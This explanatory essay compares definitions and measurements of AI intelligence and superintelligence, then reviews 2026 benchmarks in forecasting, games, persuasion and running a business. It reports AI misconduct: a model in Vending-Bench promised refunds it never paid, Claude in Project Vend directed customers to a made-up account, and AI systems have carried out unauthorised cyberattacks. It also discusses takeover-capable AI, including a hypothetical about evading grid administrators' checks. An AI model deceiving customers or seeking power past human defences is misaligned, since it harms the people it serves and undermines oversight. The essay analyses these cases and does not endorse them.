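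Chollet's measure does separate them, so it is a better guide to how a system will cope with something new, though a worse one to what the system can do today. The negotiator who has done a thousand deals may learn more slowly than his new assistant, but he will still get the better price this week. If an AI system learned to persuade people by reading most of the internet, it may have been a very inefficient learner, but that doesn't make it any less persuasive.

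The broad definition is about effective decisions, so it has to include skill that a system already has. But the fixed-resources test compares agents that start with the same information, and Chollet's formula is a serious attempt to make that comparison fair.

Chollet's measure also has technical problems. He defines its quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, so, like K, they are incomputable and depend on the choice of programming language. In practice, it is also very hard to find out how much of a solution a large AI system learned in training. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to reduce this problem. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, which makes memorised answers much less useful.

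### Is there one quantity to measure?

All three measures require someone to choose what counts and how much, whether through the default outcome, the reference machine or the list of tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that this choice is unavoidable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine that someone sorts all cognitive work into types of task, gives each type a weight, and combines the results into one number. One such scheme, Model X, might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

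Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that our usual choice of tasks favours people. Humans are helpless in the deep sea or the centre of a star, and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. We don't count this against human intelligence, so it would be unfair to put a server in the desert without a power source and conclude that its language model lacks general intelligence. They accept that general intelligence exists as an ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, which is close to the broad definition, but they object to reducing this ability to a single number.

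Psychologists have debated the same question for about a century. Legg and Hutter describe Louis Thurstone's theory of seven primary mental abilities, such as word fluency and perceptual speed, and J. P. Guilford's theory, which has 120 categories that nobody could realistically measure. A popular compromise is a hierarchy with g at the top and more specialised abilities below it, so a person can have a high g and also be unusually musical.

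In their Aeon essay *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam go further than Chilson and Schwitzgebel. They regard intelligence as a label that people attach to a jumble of separate traits that helped our ancestors survive. We apply it when somebody solves a problem in a way we didn't expect. We call California ground squirrels clever when they chew discarded rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur to disguise their scent, but not when they freeze in front of a car, although both habits usually keep squirrels alive.

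Surprise is also central to Yudkowsky's measure, which expresses in bits how surprising an outcome would be if no agent had been trying to bring it about. He adds that people aren't impressed by a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could hardly have found it. So Desmond and Haslam are probably right that our impressions of intelligence depend on the observer. But this doesn't make the abilities themselves a matter of opinion. One of their own examples is a jumping spider that plans a complicated route to its prey and follows that route even when the prey is out of sight. As they say, the spiders were doing this before any scientist noticed.

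In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Scott Alexander answers objections like these by comparing intelligence with physical strength. He says we should drop the word "strength" if arm strength turned out to have nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win fights.

Alexander's figure of 0.72 for the correlation between verbal and mathematical SAT scores shows when a general term like "intelligence" is useful and when it isn't. If the scores follow bell curves, then in a random pair of students, the one with the better verbal score also has the better maths score about 76 per cent of the time. This rises to about 93 per cent if their verbal scores are two standard deviations apart, and falls to about 56 per cent, hardly better than a guess, if they are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart. This is why Alexander can confidently compare Einstein's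 intelligence with a toddler's but not with Beethoven's.

Alexander extends the argument to AI. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, did better than its predecessors GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT. He thinks these gains have a common cause, since a larger network with more training data tends to get better at a very wide range of tasks. This is convincing for comparisons between small, old models and large, new ones. It is less useful for comparing two large models that different companies have trained for different purposes, since extra training on mathematics could improve one ability without changing the others.

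Genewein and colleagues recommend benchmark stitching, which places models that took different tests on a common scale. The more strongly results on those tests correlate, the more informative a model's position on the scale is. But the scale can only cover abilities that someone has tested, so a high position may be a poor guide to how well a system negotiates.

Some comparisons don't need a scale. In the three-environment example, an agent that earned 0.8 everywhere would beat the generalist, who earns 0.7 everywhere, whatever weights we chose. But the specialist would beat that agent under a language that gave enough weight to A. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires better performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This is close to the comparison with the generalist, so it depends much less on weights than an overall score does.

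The words "of interest" matter. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's. So to say that a machine is better than people at everything, we first have to say which environments we mean.

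## How far above humans a system must be to count

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition does not specify which domains are of interest, which humans the system is compared with, or how large a lead counts as "greatly". Two people who answer these questions differently can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

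Journalists often don't specify how much better than humans a system must be, which humans it is compared with, or at which tasks. The Associated Press (2026), in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, described superintelligence as models that "exceed human-level intelligence". That could mean models slightly better than an average adult at most office work, or models that outdo the world's best scientists in their own fields.

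### Domains, competitors and margins

A system could beat everyone at 95 out of 100 kinds of mental work, which sounds like "virtually all", and still be weak at persuading people, reading their faces, bargaining, managing a team and knowing when to wait. It would then have the same weaknesses as someone who is good at solving puzzles but is about to lose her best engineer. The percentage also depends on who wrote the list. If the list had forty branches of mathematics and a single entry for dealing with people, a system could qualify without being able to deal with people at all.

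The choice of competitor can matter even more. A system that translates Hungarian better than the median adult hasn't achieved much, since the median adult knows no Hungarian. If an ability followed a bell curve, the best of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, the distance from 100 to about 195 on the IQ scale. Tests can't measure that far out, and real abilities probably don't follow the curve there, but the gap is clearly large. A system that has to beat the best person in every domain is being compared with someone who doesn't exist, who plays chess like Kasparov and also negotiates like the best diplomat alive.

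Chess ratings measure how far one player is ahead of another. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 rating points is worth about 0.91 points per game and a lead of 800 about 0.99. Few other activities have a scale like this. One system might draft contracts ten times faster than a lawyer, another at a hundredth of the price and another with half as many mistakes, and there is no agreed way to convert these advantages into a single margin. In some games, such as noughts and crosses, no lead over a careful adult is possible, because the adult can force a draw even against a superintelligence.

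### Five definitions compared

*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale for rating AI systems. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system with roughly human-level ability across most mental work. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and her colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, which resolves the Hungarian example. They also rate how general a system is, and reserve the term "artificial superintelligence" for one that is superhuman over a wide range of non-physical tasks.

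In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem. They leave out problems with little room to improve on human performance, such as noughts and crosses. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its organisers describe superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

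The most demanding and most concrete of the five definitions comes from *From AGI to ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Definition | Domains | Competitor | Required lead | Systems that qualify in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Virtually all domains of interest | "Humans", not further specified | Great | None |
| Morris and colleagues | A wide range of non-physical tasks | The best individual | Any | None (some are superhuman in one domain) |
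| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost all prediction and steering problems with room for improvement | The best individual | Large | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "All humans" | Significant | None |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts, with ten years and the technology of 2010 | A reliable win in about a tenth of the time or less | None |

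The last column is the same for all five because today's systems already fail on the range of domains. Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" even for AGI, which they place at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their examples of recent AI work include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch and a translation of 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. Very few people could match either, but we can't infer from either how well the system would run Rosa's shop. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fail more obviously because each is superhuman in only one domain.

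The definitions would give different answers for a system slightly better than the best person at every mental task. It would be superintelligent for Morris and colleagues, but its lead would be too small for Bostrom or for Yudkowsky and Soares, and it would be nowhere near the bar in *From AGI to ASI*. (Genewein and colleagues do grant that a system at expert level in a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would arguably be a form of superintelligence.)

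"Superintelligence" can mean a system slightly better than any individual human or one that outperforms whole research fields, so an argument can easily switch from one meaning to the other. A forecaster might have good evidence that someone will soon build the weaker system, then warn about what the stronger one could do. The evidence doesn't support that warning without a further argument that the weaker system leads to the stronger one.

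### Fast minds, many minds and better minds

"All humans" in the Statement can mean each human separately or all of them working together. No individual could design and build an airliner, but companies do it every year. If a superintelligence only has to beat individuals, a large company or government may already come close to being one, since it can hire the best available person for almost any kind of work, and humanity as a whole comes closer still.

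Bostrom's book describes three forms that a superintelligence could take, one of which is a group. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises all three. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, however long they take, much as people can do things that no other animal can.

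To a mind running a thousand times faster than a human's, a supplier who took one minute to answer a question would seem to take nearly 17 hours. Such a mind would be superb at comparing contracts but would gain much less from its speed in a phone call, where it would mostly wait for the other person. The notes give the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately might finish only slightly sooner than one. Groups do better on work they can divide, such as checking ten thousand invoices. Neither speed nor numbers would help with a problem that needed an idea this kind of mind can't have, just as a thousand chimpanzees, or one very fast chimpanzee, could not draft a contract.

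Bostrom says the three forms differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each can do itself, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. For example, a fast mind could spend what feels to it like centuries working out how to build a better one. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the definitions. If the better design needed an idea beyond the fast mind's abilities, more time wouldn't help, and if it needed experiments, the fast mind would still have to wait for them to finish.

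Existing organisations also have weaknesses that keep them from beating individuals at everything. According to the notes, companies and governments are slow compared with the people in them. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but the company did its thinking months or years earlier, when managers wrote the procedures. A company can also be much worse than its staff at holding a conversation, even if it plans better than they do.

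It is also unclear how much a group gains from extra members. A reader of the notes observed that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700, and very few scientists, yet produced Newton. By his count, the number of significant advances per scientist then fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't read or even notice most of what their colleagues publish. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, thought earlier scientists had simply done the easy experiments. His first experiment in the field was simple, the second was substantially harder, and the third was harder still.

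If the difficulty is coordination, a large group of AI copies that share what they learn could overtake human groups quite easily, but the copies would run into the same difficulty as humans if the problems themselves get harder. The reader's count doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it, and what counts as a "significant advance" is a judgement that may favour older discoveries.

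Bostrom sets the threshold high enough to exclude existing organisations. A collective superintelligence must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, and today's companies and scientific communities are current cognitive systems. So humanity may be far more capable than any of its members, but it doesn't count as a superintelligence until it becomes far more capable than it is now.

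### Ten thousand experts in 2010

Genewein and colleagues also compare superintelligence with groups of people, partly to avoid having to say where one AI system ends and another begins. They say a single superintelligence may be a collective of millions of copies working in parallel. Comparing millions of copies with one person would be unfair, so they compare them with the best that a large, well-coordinated group of people could hypothetically achieve.

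Twenty thousand experts working on one problem for ten years would put in 200,000 years of work, or 5,000 forty-year careers. That is roughly the effort of a whole research field or a large corporation. The AI system has to reliably do better than the experts, and should need at most a tenth of the time, or about a year.

The experts are limited to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable. Without a fixed date, the experts could use the latest AI systems, and the bar would rise with every new model. They could even spend a few years building a superintelligence and let it solve the problem, so no AI system could ever be clearly ahead of them.

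Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which a system is superintelligent once a large group of humans can't improve its results. They rejected it partly because this bar might be much higher, since people using AI could perhaps remain helpful for a long time. They also worried that readers would conclude people had become obsolete, even though it would still take people to get the system to produce things they find worthwhile.

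The chosen bar is clear enough to think about but very hard to test, because a direct test would require hiring 20,000 experts, taking away their modern software and waiting ten years. For some problems, we could instead check whether a system can do in a year what a research field did in the decade before 2010. The system would need to do this without having learned the answer from its training data, which is difficult to ensure for published research.

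The definition also specifies the experts' technology but not their budget, so the comparison isn't a fixed-resources test. This matters little in pure mathematics, but in drug development an AI system with no laboratory might lose to 20,000 chemists with a hundred laboratories, even if it made better decisions.

### Putting a formula on the margin

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) tries to replace words like "greatly" with numbers. It is modelled on the scale of the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they can use. Its levels run from simple office automation at 0 to full AGI at 4 and superintelligence at 5.

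An evaluator sorts tasks into families, such as coding or negotiation, and gives the same tasks to the AI system and to a team of human experts under the same constraints. Each attempt gets a quality score between 0 and 1. In each family, the system's margin over the experts is

m = (system's average − experts' average) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

where n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the standard deviation of the gap between the two scores from task to task. The system covers a family if its margin reaches a threshold, for which Chojecki suggests 2. Coverage is the share of families it covers.

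The table applies this to an invented system and three families.

| Family | Tasks (n) | Experts' average | System's average | Lead | s | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| Contract drafting | 25 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.7 |

In negotiation, for instance, s ÷ √n is 0.60 ÷ 5 = 0.12, so the margin is 0.20 ÷ 0.12, or about 1.7. The system covers two of the three families, so its coverage is 0.67. For superintelligence, Chojecki requires coverage of at least 0.95 and a margin of at least 2 in every family, which already implies coverage of 1. He notices the overlap and keeps the lower figure as a reminder. With twenty families, a system that failed only negotiation would still have coverage of 0.95, but it wouldn't meet the margin requirement.

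Coding has the largest margin in the table but the smallest lead. The system is barely better than the experts at coding, but its lead hardly varies across a hundred tasks, so we can be confident that it is real. In negotiation, the system is much better on average, but its results are erratic. If the evaluator set 100 negotiation tasks instead of 25, and the average lead and s stayed the same, the margin would double to about 3.3 and coverage would rise to 1, even though the system hadn't improved. The formula therefore measures how sure we are that the system is better rather than how much better it is, which is what Bostrom's "greatly" refers to.

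Another of Chojecki's conditions is meant to require a large lead. He combines ten abilities, such as planning, memory and coordination, into an index between 0 and 1, and requires a superintelligence to score two steps above the AGI level. In one version, each step divides the distance to a perfect score by about 2.7, so a system that reached AGI at 0.90 would need about 0.986 to count as a superintelligence.

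But each ability has a reference target that counts as 1, and the index ignores anything above it. If the target is an expert team's performance, a system that equals the experts gets the same score as one a thousand times better, so the index can't show how far a system exceeds expert level. Chojecki also allows the target to be the highest possible score on a very hard test, which leaves more room to distinguish systems above expert level.

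Unlike the five definitions above, Chojecki's scale also requires the system to keep improving itself, without slowing down, in at least 80 per cent of the task families. One of the ten abilities is the system's ability to revise its own methods, and because the index multiplies the ability scores together, a zero for any of them makes the index zero. A model that was frozen after training and never changed how it worked would score zero, even if it outperformed every research institute on Earth and so counted as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition.

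Chojecki also proves that, under certain conditions, a system he calls "baby AGI" becomes a superintelligence after using a finite amount of resources. One condition is that any margin below the threshold grows by at least some fixed amount for each unit of resources, so the margins obviously reach the threshold eventually. The theorem assumes this rate of improvement, but the difficult question is whether real systems would sustain it.

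### Thresholds that depend on the defences

People who worry about losing control of AI often care more about whether humanity could stop a system than whether it beats experts on tests. Some of them think the word "superintelligence" has become too weak, because others now use it for models that are very good at certain coding tasks but drift off task on longer projects. One proposal is to stop defending the word and use "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI far more intelligent than humanity as a whole. The phrase is deliberately clumsy so that people won't want to borrow it for ordinary products.

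Under this proposal, an AI can be better than any individual without being overwhelming. People might be able to keep such a "moderate" superintelligence under control, but that doesn't make it safe. A company might run many of them, each useful and none threatening by itself. Together, they might gradually steer decisions in ways that gave them more influence. They might also help build an overwhelming superintelligence.

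Critics of the term "overwhelming" objected that it doesn't describe an amount of intelligence, because whether an AI overwhelms us also depends on how well we defend ourselves. One of them suggested "takeover-capable AI" instead, which doesn't imply any particular level of intelligence. A few individuals in history have conquered large parts of the known world without being vastly cleverer than everyone around them, and an AI might do the same with ordinary methods, such as persuading people that they'd be better off following it.

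Suppose an AI system needs 20 hours to break into the network that controls a country's power stations. The administrators will probably catch it if they check for intruders every eight hours, but probably not if they check once a week. The system is equally intelligent in both cases, but whether it could take over the network may depend on how often the administrators check.

A system could therefore become takeover-capable overnight without changing, if a government cut its security budget or someone gave the system ten times as many computers. Its developers couldn't rule this out by testing the system alone. Better security can also keep a system below the threshold, even if nobody makes the system less intelligent.

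The Associated Press notes that AI systems have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. These attacks show that AI systems can get past some defences, but they are far from showing that a system could take control and keep it while governments and companies tried to take it back. An AI that people can't control also differs from one that they can control but that could build an uncontrollable successor if it got hold of enough computers. The controllable AI may be no threat by itself as long as people limit its computers, but that precaution might come too late for an AI that people can't control.

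"Takeover-capable" is much closer to the outcome reading of intelligence than to the capacity reading. The term is useful for deciding what to guard against, but it can't support an argument that intelligence leads to power, because it already assumes the power. Making that argument requires showing how good a system's decisions must be, given a particular starting position and particular defences, for the system to become takeover-capable.

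### Official and commercial uses

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Six days earlier, Croxton (2026) had described the plan in *'Super Intelligence'* as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

The order justifies the new name on the grounds that frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", according to the full text in the Hindustan Times. But its definition doesn't require a system to do this. For now, "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. Section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code defines that as machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that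 influence a real or virtual environment.

Under the statute, a spam filter is a Super Intelligence because it predicts which emails are junk and moves them to another folder, and so is a program that recommends films. The statute's definition resembles the division of intelligence into prediction and steering, but it sets no minimum level of skill, because Congress wanted to describe a kind of technology and had no reason to exclude weak examples.

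The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities it describes. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that only Congress can change the statute, and that the order leaves open whether the proposal will be public. In early December there was no public sign of it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the adviser had missed the deadline or delivered the proposal privately. A definition based closely on the order might not set a threshold, because the order describes frontier systems as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity, and that description also fits ordinary software such as spreadsheets.

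The order does not bind private companies, though Trump has since tried to extend the new name to them. In late November he said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost analysis, and could face a free-speech challenge. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details.

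Technology companies had already begun using the word more loosely. In 2025, Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people achieve their own goals. This describes the product's purpose but not how capable it must be. Later that year, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft announced work on "humanist superintelligence", which would serve people and could specialise in a single field. Microsoft had earlier used the term "medical superintelligence" when it reported on a system for diagnosing difficult cases. If surpassing humans in one field is enough, chess programs have been superintelligent since the late 1990s or soon after.

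The looser uses could cause trouble in legislation. On 23 September, six days before Trump signed the order, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that two progressive members of Congress wanted to ban superintelligence. Such a ban would apply to systems that nobody has built yet if it used the October 2025 Statement's meaning, but to spam filters if it used the executive order's.

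Legislators can avoid that by writing their own definition, but a ban on development needs a definition that regulators can apply before the system exists. All five definitions in the table depend on how well a finished system performs. To stop a company from building a superintelligent system, a regulator would have to use something else, such as the computing power the company planned to use or the results of its previous model. Neither reliably predicts how the next model will compare with the best human negotiator.

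## How well current AI systems make decisions

AI systems have become extremely good at the problems that the narrow definition of intelligence covers. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When the research group Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent. OpenAI reported a score of 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra when it announced the model in September 2026.

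A month later, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether every step is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

A system that can do all this might still make bad decisions, such as ordering 300 heaters without enough evidence. To find out, researchers have to test it on decisions where the facts are uncertain, other people are involved, or nobody has defined a good answer.

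### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good test of prediction because nobody can look up the answer in advance. In the Metaculus Cup, hundreds of entrants estimate things like the future price of oil, and those who stay closest to the truth for longest get the most points. An AI system won for the first time on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

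The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered only about the next four months. With hundreds of entrants, who comes first also depends a lot on luck.

Metaculus ran a stricter comparison earlier in 2026, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of leading bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined the forecasts within each team and scored the bots at −1.25, where zero means the teams were equally accurate and a negative score means the professionals did better. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may really have been slightly better. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. When forecasters were scored individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

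ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems' performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

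Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas their accuracy normally comes from discussing and updating them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

A less obvious problem is that entrants can get a respectable score by copying existing forecasts. Half the questions come from prediction platforms, and entrants see the platform's current forecast, or price, before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculated how much this matters. On the index below, higher is better.

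| Forecaster on market questions, August 2026 | Score |
|---|---|
| Says 50 per cent every time | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (from 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models would have done better if they had just copied the market price. They scored very low without it, partly because they lacked information that competing systems can get with tools. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so their comparison with Cassi is fair in this respect. But of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it, after allowing for the number of comparisons.

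The bots also read far more than people can. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen writes that he thinks AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but that the bots make up for this by doing research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Speed of this kind counts as intelligence on the broad definition, but none of these tournaments separates its effect from that of the paywalled data some companies buy for their bots, which is a resource rather than intelligence.

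Most of the questions also ask only what will happen, but Rosa would want to know whether her supplier would raise his prices if she threatened to leave. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there think the systems have improved but are still worse than the best superforecasters.

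The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to check forecasts about options that nobody took. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing, and see what difference it makes. We imagined rerunning Rosa and Martin's shop in the same way, though a game is much simpler than a shop.

### Exploring unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, requires a player to act as well as predict, unlike forecasting. The player gets a simple game with no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

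ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, first gave the games to about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An AI system scores higher if it needs fewer actions, so it can't do well by trying every button thousands of times.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with two versions of the software that connects a model to a game. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard version, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the Provider Adapter, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

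Many news reports compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol got its score with the Standard version. The like-for-like improvement, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, is still very large. Software also matters a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how Sol did much better once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories.

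The Standard version gives a fairer score for ranking models from different companies because it treats them alike. The Provider Adapter is probably fairer for comparing models with people, since a person playing the game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. If Martin forgot everything except his notes after each phone call, he would run the shop badly, but we wouldn't blame his judgement. The Provider Adapter removes this handicap, though an AI system's stored reasoning is somewhere between a good memory, which counts as intelligence, and a notebook, which doesn't.

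With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. This is good evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar system from very little experience, at least compared with a typical member of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

It also warns that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The same move in the same position always has the same effect, whereas a supplier who made a concession last time may refuse this time because he remembers it.

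### Persuading strangers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI system or a human, without being told which, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

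The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of these were world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win £1,000. Some later returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

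| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without these limits | 13 to 14 |

The last comparison in the table comes close to isolating the choice of what to say, because the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length. Under those limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Without the limits, it answered in under a second with messages of about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Its advantage over them came from making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation without the limits compared with about 12 under them.

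Drawing with some of the best debaters in the world is still remarkable, but part of the AI's strategy came from people. The researchers had told it to persuade by giving information, which had worked best in earlier studies. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. An agent whose only goal is to persuade may therefore do well by being careless with the truth, and the broad definition of intelligence counts this in its favour.

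The researchers also tested whether people would act. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Professional canvassers raised about 7p more per person than the control conversation did, and the AI raised about 21p more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years, but they normally ask for larger sums and don't work by text.

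The effects of both AI and human persuasion faded. In a follow-up a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested, and that the participants were strangers. The negotiator with average test scores waits while the other side talks, and he may deal with the same people again next year. Producing facts quickly would be a poor substitute for that patience or for a continuing relationship.

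### Running a business

Vending-Bench is much closer to Rosa and Martin's work. In the second version, which Andon Labs released in late 2025, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, bargain by email, order stock and set prices, and its score is its bank balance at the end. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, the best result up to then. Newer models have come out since, so this result doesn't show the limit of current models.

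Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, but this figure is calculated and doesn't come from a human player. One person played the original version and finished with less than the best model's average. A single player is a weak baseline, especially if that person has never run a vending machine.

Every model starts with the same money in the same market, so Vending-Bench is a fairly good fixed-resources test. Scores also depend on memory, because a model has to keep track of orders and deliveries over thousands of steps. Opus 4.6 made some of its money by promising refunds it didn't pay. The simulated year ends before this can ruin its reputation, so decisions that would be bad for a real shop may raise the score.

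In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a real shop that sold snacks and other goods to Anthropic's staff. The shop lost money in its first trial, in 2025. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and told some of them to send money to an account that didn't exist. Someone who is good at puzzles but bad with people might also give those discounts, but would be unlikely to make up an account.

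By the second report, in December 2025, the shop was mostly making a profit. Anthropic had switched to newer models, but it had also given them better tools and required them to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. It thought the added procedures had helped a lot. So some of the improvement came from decisions by Anthropic's staff, and we can't tell how much came from the models. Customers could still talk the models into bad ideas, including a contract for onions that would have broken American law.

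Project Vend was more realistic than the simulation because it had real customers and real money, but no human manager ran the same shop for comparison. Many customers also tried to trick the AI for fun, a problem most shopkeepers don't face.

### Long tasks and research judgement

A common measure of progress on longer work is the "time horizon" of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to an AI system. It fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

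chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

where t is how long the task takes a person and k is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length at which the system succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and k is 1, the system has an 80 per cent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour one.

A system with a two-hour horizon might finish a task in five minutes rather than work for two hours. METR would count only whether it succeeded, so speed doesn't directly affect the measure, but the tools that the system can use do.

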